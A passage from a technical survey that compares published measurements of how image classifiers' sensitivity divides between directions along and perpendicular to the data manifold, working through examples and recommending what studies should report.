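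### Face classifiers

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures the same fraction in networks that identify people from photographs. The tangent spaces come from the decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For 64 × 64 colour images, this decoder takes 256 latent numbers as input, so a random vector has a fraction of 0.144.

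The table gives the results for two ordinary classifiers and for three versions of FaceNet that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned to increase the fraction.

| Network | Fraction | s | R | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | about 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.1 | – |
| FaceNet | 0.175 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 96.5% |
| FaceNet, version A | 0.253 | 0.06 | 3.2 | 94.9% |
| FaceNet, version B | 0.339 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 93.8% |
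| FaceNet, version C | 0.406 | 0.16 | 9.3 | 91.8% |

The ordinary networks are barely more sensitive per tangent direction than per normal one. This may be partly because the decoder has more directions than the data manifold. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the dimension of CelebA, the source of these faces, was 26. If the true dimension is 26 and the decoder's other 230 directions behave like average normal ones, the true R is about 6 for FaceNet and 1.8 for VGG16.

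Peng and colleagues also compared VGG16 networks saved at different stages of training. The tangent fraction stayed fairly steady while test accuracy varied, which is further evidence that generalization can improve without an improvement in alignment.

In the fine-tuned versions, alignment rose as accuracy fell, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a trade-off. But their training objective rewards the alignment of the sum of the logit gradients, not of each gradient separately. They justify this with an inequality stating that the sum's fraction never exceeds the average of the individual fractions, which is not true in general. If the tangent direction is horizontal, the gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5) each have a fraction of about 0.2, but their sum, (2, 0), has a fraction of 1. As an earlier section showed, the sum of the logits can also change without changing the class probabilities,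 so the training may have partly aligned something that has no effect on classification.

For larger images of 224 × 224 pixels, Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 classifier and the 512-dimensional latent space of StyleGAN, a face generator. They measured the gradient of a classification loss at generated faces while adjusting the faces to resemble a chosen person. The fractions were only slightly above the random value of 0.058, so R was slightly above 1. The fractions stayed low even as the classifier's confidence in the chosen identity increased.

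The results of Bordt et al. and Peng et al. come mainly from convolutional networks trained on fairly narrow tasks. Neither group measured a vision transformer, the architecture behind many recent large vision models.

### Relative off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues call a network ρ-off-manifold robust if its mean squared response to the normal part of random noise is at most ρ times its response to all of the noise. For very small Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two responses is the normal share, 1 − s, so the tangent response exceeds the normal response only if s is above 0.5.

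They tested ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and estimated the tangent spaces with an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions. With k = 128 and d = 3,072, s exceeds 0.5 only if R is above 23. But their experiments used tangent and normal perturbations of the same length. If these are small, a network responds more strongly to the tangent perturbation whenever R > 1. A network with R = 5 would easily pass this test, although its normal share would be 0.82.

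Srinivas and colleagues trained the classifiers with different amounts of regularization, using three main methods. One penalises the squared length of the input gradient, another adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and the third is adversarial training. For each trained network, they measured how far the vector of class probabilities moved in response to each kind of perturbation. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found the same three regimes for every method:

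- **Weak robustness:** With little or no regularization, the networks are accurate but respond more strongly to normal perturbations than to tangent ones.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** With more regularization, the normal response falls below the tangent response, which stays roughly constant. Accuracy remains high.
- **Excessive robustness:** With even more regularization, the tangent response falls too, and accuracy drops steeply.

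The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this classifier's gradients are tangent to the part of the data manifold that carries label information.

The proposed explanation resembles the one for contractive autoencoders. The gradient penalty penalizes sensitivity equally in all directions, but the network needs some tangent sensitivity to tell the training images apart, so the normal part shrinks first.

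A linear regression with two inputs reproduces the three regimes. Input t has variance 1, so it counts as tangent, and input n has variance 0.001, so it counts as normal. The label is t + 3n, where n represents a faint texture that helps predict the label. With a penalty of λ times the squared length of the gradient, each fitted slope is its true value multiplied by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of that input.

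| λ | Slope along t | Slope along n | R | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 13 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 28,000 | 0.26 |

Here, the unregularized model's normal sensitivity slightly improves its predictions, so it is not arbitrary. Real classifiers may likewise rely on faint details that an autoencoder with 128 latent numbers leaves out. The CIFAR-10 results alone cannot show whether their normal sensitivity comes from such details or is left over from the initial weights.

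Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with scores from diffusion models, using a measure of how similar two images look to people. On CIFAR-10 and a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, similarity peaked at intermediate regularization. Similarity is only indirect evidence about s, because two vectors can look alike and still have different tangent shares. They measured only this similarity on ImageNet, so their comparison of tangent and normal responses is limited to CIFAR-10.

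Another test used MNIST digits with a fixed letter A placed above or below each one, and added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The result shows that the networks respond mainly to the relevant part of the image. Most of the noise on the digit is also normal to the data manifold, so the test does not compare tangent and normal sensitivity.

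### In-manifold and normal adversarial risk

Perturbations can also be assessed by whether they cause errors, rather than by how much they change the output. The standard adversarial risk is the proportion of inputs for which some perturbation of length at most ε causes an error. Wenjia Zhang and colleagues define two restricted versions of this risk in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022, extended in 2024). The in-manifold risk counts only perturbations that lead to other points on the manifold, and the normal risk counts only perturbations perpendicular to it. They find these perturbations with a method from *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, which searches separately for the most harmful small change along the manifold and the most harmful one perpendicular to it.

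Unlike the squared Frobenius norms, the two restricted risks do not always sum to the standard risk. Zhang and colleagues prove that the standard risk can be positive even when both restricted risks are zero. Suppose the data all belong to one class and are spread evenly along the horizontal axis from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, and a classifier is wrong only inside a circle of radius 0.05 around the point (0, 0.1). With ε = 0.2, no move along the data or straight up or down from them reaches the circle, so both restricted risks are zero. Diagonal moves reach it from 14 per cent of the data, so the standard risk is positive.

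The risks also depend on each input's distance from the decision boundary. If a two-class network is locally linear and its logit difference m has a gradient of length G, the shortest perturbation that changes the class has length m/G. The shortest tangent perturbation that changes the class is 1/√s times as long, and the shortest normal one is 1/√(1 − s) times as long.

Doubling m doubles all three lengths and can reduce all three risks but leaves s unchanged, so a risk split cannot replace a Jacobian split.

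These lengths also show that a high R does not protect a network against normal attacks. For the MNIST32 classifier, where s = 0.10 and R = 11, the shortest tangent perturbation is about three times as long as the shortest normal one. The average normal direction has much less effect than the average tangent one, but an attack can combine the effects of all 1,014 normal directions.

### Apparent and real disagreements

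The claim that gradients align with the data manifold seems to contradict the claim that most sensitivity is normal. Bordt and colleagues base the first on a comparison with a random vector, which amounts to R > 1. The second means s < 0.5. Both are true whenever R lies between 1 and (d − k)/k, which is 101 for MNIST32, 20 for Bordt and colleagues' version of CIFAR-10 and 47 for the small face images. All the standard networks with a published mean fraction are in this range, and so is the adversarially trained MNIST32 network. (Kang and colleagues' finding that training concentrates the Jacobian in the leading components of hidden-layer activity is likewise compatible with a large remainder outside them.)

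The distinction between s and R does not resolve the disagreement over standard CIFAR-10 classifiers. Bordt and colleagues' gradients give an R of about 1.6, while Srinivas and colleagues' perturbations suggest an R below 1 for networks with little or no regularization. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- Bordt and colleagues trained and tested a VGG16 network on autoencoder reconstructions, which contain no detail that the decoder cannot produce. Srinivas and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and appear to have used the original photographs, in which such detail can help to identify the class but counts as normal.
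- Bordt and colleagues differentiated one logit, while Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in all the class probabilities. The two can split differently even at the same image.
- Srinivas and colleagues used perturbations of finite length, so curvature in the network's response could have added to the effect of normal steps.

Measuring both quantities in the same network, on original photographs and on their reconstructions, would separate these explanations. If R rose above 1 only on the reconstructions, the missing detail would be the likely cause. If R were above 1 for the gradients but below 1 for the perturbations on both sets of images, the cause would more likely be the choice of output or the step size.

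## Interpreting published random-perturbation results

Suppose networks A and B take inputs with d = 1,024 coordinates from a data manifold with k = 10, and both have a squared Jacobian norm of 10 at some image. The tangent part contributes 1 and the normal part 9 in A, and these values are swapped in B. Isotropic noise with σ = 0.1 gives an expected squared response of 0.1 in both networks, so this measurement doesn't distinguish them. Restricting the noise to the tangent space, with the same σ, gives 0.01 in A and 0.09 in B, a ninefold difference in squared response to changes along the data manifold.

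### Sensitivity along three kinds of ellipse

For the ellipse experiment mentioned in the first section, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer on MNIST 128 times. They then moved the input around closed paths, computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities along the way, and averaged the results over the 128 networks. The paths were

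- random ellipses around the origin, whose points are about as long as the training images but almost certainly nowhere near a real digit
- ellipses through three training images of different digits
- ellipses through three training images of the same digit.

Novak and colleagues construct an ellipse through three images by mapping the images to the corners of an equilateral triangle, drawing the circle through the corners, and mapping the circle back to input space. Halfway along the arc from image a to image b, the input is ⅔a + ⅔b − ⅓c, which looks like two overlaid digits with a faint negative of a third. If all three images show the same digit, this blend is more likely to resemble a real digit, so the path should stay closer to the data. Novak and colleagues note that this may not hold for more complex datasets.

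The Jacobian norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. On the other paths, it dropped sharply near each training image. Between training images, it was higher when the images showed different digits than when they showed the same digit.

The number of hidden units that switched between active and inactive, which marks crossings between the network's linear regions, followed the same pattern.

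### Location versus direction

Novak and colleagues conclude that trained networks are more robust near the training data manifold than away from it. As noted in the first section, this compares sensitivity at different locations, not in different directions at the same location. Suppose the squared Jacobian norm is 10 at a training image and 1,000 halfway to the next. Both A and B fit this result, although the per-direction ratio R at the training image is about 11 for A and 910 for B. A network with a tangent part of 0.05 and a normal part of 9.95 also fits, with an R of only 0.5.

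"Less sensitive on the manifold" refers to where sensitivity is measured, not to the direction of the change. The response to a small step off the manifold from a training image depends on the normal part of the Jacobian there, which is included in the low value that Novak and colleagues measured. Their result therefore limits both the tangent and normal parts near the training data, since neither can exceed the total, but does not determine which is larger.

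The switch counts do depend on direction, because they include only changes along the path. But at image c, the ellipse runs parallel to a − b, the difference between the other two images, and that direction has no special relation to the tangent space at c.

When comparing different networks, Novak and colleagues counted switches along another path, which passes through horizontally shifted copies of a single image and is roughly tangent to the data manifold. But the count measures how often the network's slope changes, not how steep it is. It also depends strongly on the number of units and did not generally correlate with generalization across networks of different sizes.

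### Softmax saturation

The drop in the Jacobian norm near training images could come partly from the softmax function, whose derivatives shrink as the network becomes confident. Novak and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this effect:

‖J‖_F ≈ √M · (1 − p) · √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1).

Here n is the number of classes, p is the probability of the correct class, and M is the average squared length of a logit's gradient. The formula assumes that all logit gradients have about the same length at every input, that they are roughly perpendicular to each other, and that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The table shows the results for ten classes and M = 1.

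| Probability of the correct class | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 |
| 0.999 | 0.0012 |

The norm falls by a factor of about 280 from the first row to the last, even though the logit gradients do not change. A network that fits its training set perfectly is probably very confident at most training images and less so between images of different digits. The norm of the probability Jacobian would then be smaller near the training images even if the logits were equally sensitive everywhere.

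Saturation probably does not explain the whole drop, because hidden units also switched less often near training images, and the softmax does not affect that switching. Repeating the ellipse experiment with differences between logits would show how much of the drop remains.

A similar problem arises for individual test images. Novak and colleagues found that the images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. A very small norm indicates confidence rather than accuracy, because a network that assigns a probability of 0.999 to the wrong class is just as saturated as one that assigns it to the right class.

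### Comparing thousands of networks

Novak and colleagues also tested whether less sensitive networks generalize better. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after cropping the images to 24 × 24 pixels. The networks had 2 to 65 layers, with 1 to 65,536 units per layer. They also differed in activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and initial weights.

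To separate generalization from the ability to fit the training data, the study included only networks with perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 (2,160 networks) or at least 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 (2,097 networks). It compared each network's average Jacobian norm at test images with its generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Networks with lower norms tended to have smaller gaps. A smaller experiment with fixed training settings gave the same result.

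They then compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. True labels, data augmentation, ReLU units and training on small batches each gave a smaller gap and a lower Jacobian norm than the alternative.

Differences in confidence could also produce part of this correlation. Suppose two networks have the same logit gradients (M = 1). The first assigns the correct class a probability of 0.5 on 10 per cent of test images and 0.999 on the rest. The second uses the same two probabilities, but assigns 0.5 on 30 per cent of images. By the formula above, their average norms are 0.033 and 0.097. The second network's norm is almost three times as large because it is unsure more often, and networks that are unsure more often usually have lower test accuracy.

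Novak and colleagues report that the logit Jacobian was less predictive of test performance than the probability Jacobian, but do not show the data. We would expect this if confidence carried some of the information. But Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the correlation of each measure with the test loss.

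| Measure | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Response to isotropic noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Novak and colleagues measure generalization by the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scale of the logits as well as on which logit is largest. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing all logits by α leaves the accuracy unchanged but divides the loss by roughly α and the noise sensitivity by α². Part of the correlation between logit sensitivity and test loss may therefore come from their shared dependence on scale.

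They define noise sensitivity as the variance of the change in the average output, which adds another complication. For logits, this average has no effect on the class probabilities. For probabilities, the average is always one divided by the number of classes, so the formula would give zero, and the noise result presumably comes from a different calculation.

### Possible explanations for the correlation

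Suppose the correlation between sensitivity and generalization remains after controlling for confidence and logit scale. It could still arise in several ways.

**The tangent and normal parts vary together.** A change in architecture or initial weights can scale the whole Jacobian, so the total would track whichever part matters. Forouzesh and colleagues provide some evidence for such a common factor. They measured the noise sensitivity of networks before training and found that it was strongly related to the test loss after training. An untrained network has not seen the data, so its sensitivity should have no systematic relation to the manifold. For fully connected ReLU networks with standard normal weights, they derive a sensitivity of

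(d/m)(H/2)^L σ²,

where m is the number of outputs, L the number of layers and H the number of units in each hidden layer. With four layers, doubling the width therefore multiplies the sensitivity by 16, whatever the data look like.

**If the tangent part dominates the total**, a low Jacobian norm would mean that the network's output changes slowly along the data, which could help it generalize between training images. But published tangent shares for ordinary image classifiers are mostly well below 0.5. Novak and colleagues' cropped images have d = 1,728. If k is between 13 and 34, as Pope and colleagues' estimates and the newer ones suggest for CIFAR-10, the tangent part exceeds half of the total only if R is above a threshold between 50 (for k = 34) and 132 (for k = 13). Nobody appears to have measured R in these fully connected networks.

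**Normal sensitivity itself affects generalization.** Real images vary slightly in directions that an estimated tangent space leaves out. A network whose Jacobian has a large normal part could amplify this variation into large output changes and misclassify some test images. Normal sensitivity would have no such effect if all test images lay exactly on the manifold, because their outputs would not depend on the normal part.

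Even then, a correlation would not prove that normal sensitivity causes errors. Novak and colleagues multiplied the usual standard deviation of the initial weights by factors between 0.5 and 8. In the earlier regression on a subspace, raising this factor from 0.5 to 8 would alone multiply the squared normal part by 256 while leaving the error on new data unchanged. In a deep network, larger initial weights could increase both the normal part and the generalization gap without one causing the other.

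One could separate these explanations by computing ‖J P_T‖²_F and ‖J P_N‖²_F for each network at the same test images, using differences between logits, and then comparing networks that match on one quantity but differ on the other.

| Explanation | Same normal part, different tangent parts | Same tangent part, different normal parts |
|---|---|---|
| The parts vary together | Few such networks | Few such networks |
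| The tangent part matters | Gap grows with the tangent part | No trend |
| The normal part matters | No trend | Gap grows with the normal part |

If the two parts nearly always vary together, comparing their effects requires changing one of them deliberately. Jacobsen and colleagues show that once the network fits its labels, training with tangent noise penalises only the tangent part of the gradient. By the same derivation, noise restricted to the normal space would penalise only the normal part. Training otherwise identical networks with each kind of noise would show which part affects the gap. Because the normal space has many more dimensions, the noise levels should be chosen to reduce the two parts by similar amounts.

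### When the Jacobian norm and class geometry disagree

A lower Jacobian norm does not always come with a better class layout. Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with five methods and compared the Jacobian of its internal features with a class-layout score. The score is the average feature-space distance between images of the same class divided by the average feature-space distance between class centres, so lower scores mean tighter, better separated classes.

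Two of the methods use noisy copies of the training images. Noise matching penalises differences between the features of the clean and noisy images, while the other method trains on both without this penalty. Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the output under a small perturbation chosen to change the output as much as possible.

| Training method | Jacobian norm | Layout score, clean images | Layout score, noise with σ = 0.1 |
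|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.461 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.01 | 1.276 | 1.524 |
| Noise matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.050 |
| Noisy copies only | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.262 |
| Ordinary training | 34.58 | 1.093 | 1.584 |

Adversarial training gave the lowest Jacobian norm but the worst layout score on clean images. With noise of σ = 0.1, its score rose by only 0.11, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training, and was then the better of the two. A low Jacobian norm therefore went with a layout that changed less under noise.

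The clean score depends only on the features of unperturbed real images, so two encoders that agree on the data manifold have the same score however much the normal parts of their Jacobians differ. A method could therefore greatly reduce the Jacobian norm by shrinking the normal part without separating the classes any better.

Feature scale may also contribute to the disagreement. Multiplying all features by 0.1 also multiplies the Jacobian norm by 0.1, but it leaves the layout score unchanged because both distances in the ratio shrink equally. Rajput mentions changes in scale as a possible factor. Dividing the Jacobian norm by the average distance between class centres would remove this effect.

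Rajput's main explanation is that adversarial training suppresses sensitivity in the direction of the attack and leaves the remaining sensitivity concentrated in other directions. Testing this requires measuring sensitivity in those directions, but the experiments do not split the Jacobian into tangent and normal parts. For the ordinarily trained network, Rajput projected the Jacobian onto 50 leading directions of the loss gradient, after removing the five strongest signal directions. These 50 directions accounted for 26 per cent of the total squared response, compared with 1.6 per cent for 50 random directions out of 3,072. But by the chain rule, every loss gradient is a combination of the rows of the encoder's Jacobian, so these directions should account for a large share of the response whether or not they are tangent to the data.

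The study is a single-author preprint, first posted in April 2026. The table's results come from three runs for adversarial training and one run for each of the other methods. The ordinarily trained network reached only about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 80 per cent for the three methods in the middle rows. The ranking may differ for larger or better trained networks.

### What a study should report

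The following table gives the most useful quantities for networks A and B. The responses are expected squared changes in the output.

| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension d | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension k | 10 | 10 |
| Noise level σ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output | Logit difference | Logit difference |
| Response to isotropic noise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response to tangent noise | 0.01 | 0.09 |
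| Tangent share s (random baseline 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Per-direction ratio R | 11 | 910 |

The study should report the value of k, the method used to estimate it, and results for at least one smaller and one larger value. It should also specify whether it reports s or √s, and give the matching random baseline.

A noise level can be interpreted only if the scale of the input is known. Novak and colleagues rescale their inputs to mean zero and variance one. If the original pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.25, a σ of 0.1 after rescaling would correspond to 0.025 before it. Reporting the response at both σ and σ/2 lets readers check whether the linear term dominates. A study that uses class probabilities should also report the network's average confidence so that readers can judge the effect of saturation.

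Tangent noise is the most useful addition to an existing noise test. Given a basis for the tangent space, it needs no more forward passes than isotropic noise. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that their pixel noise may be unrealistic and suggest perturbing the latent code of a generative model instead. But adding independent noise of equal variance to each latent coordinate generally does not produce equal variance in each tangent direction. With the earlier decoder g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) at z = (1, 2), the variance would be six times as large in one tangent direction as in the perpendicular one.

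Jacobsen and colleagues give the correction. If J_g is the decoder's Jacobian, the latent noise should have covariance

σ²(J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹.

To first order, the noise in the decoded image then has variance σ² in every tangent direction and zero variance in every normal direction. In the example, this requires a variance of σ²/3 for z₁ and 5σ²/6 for z₂, with a covariance of −σ²/3 between them.
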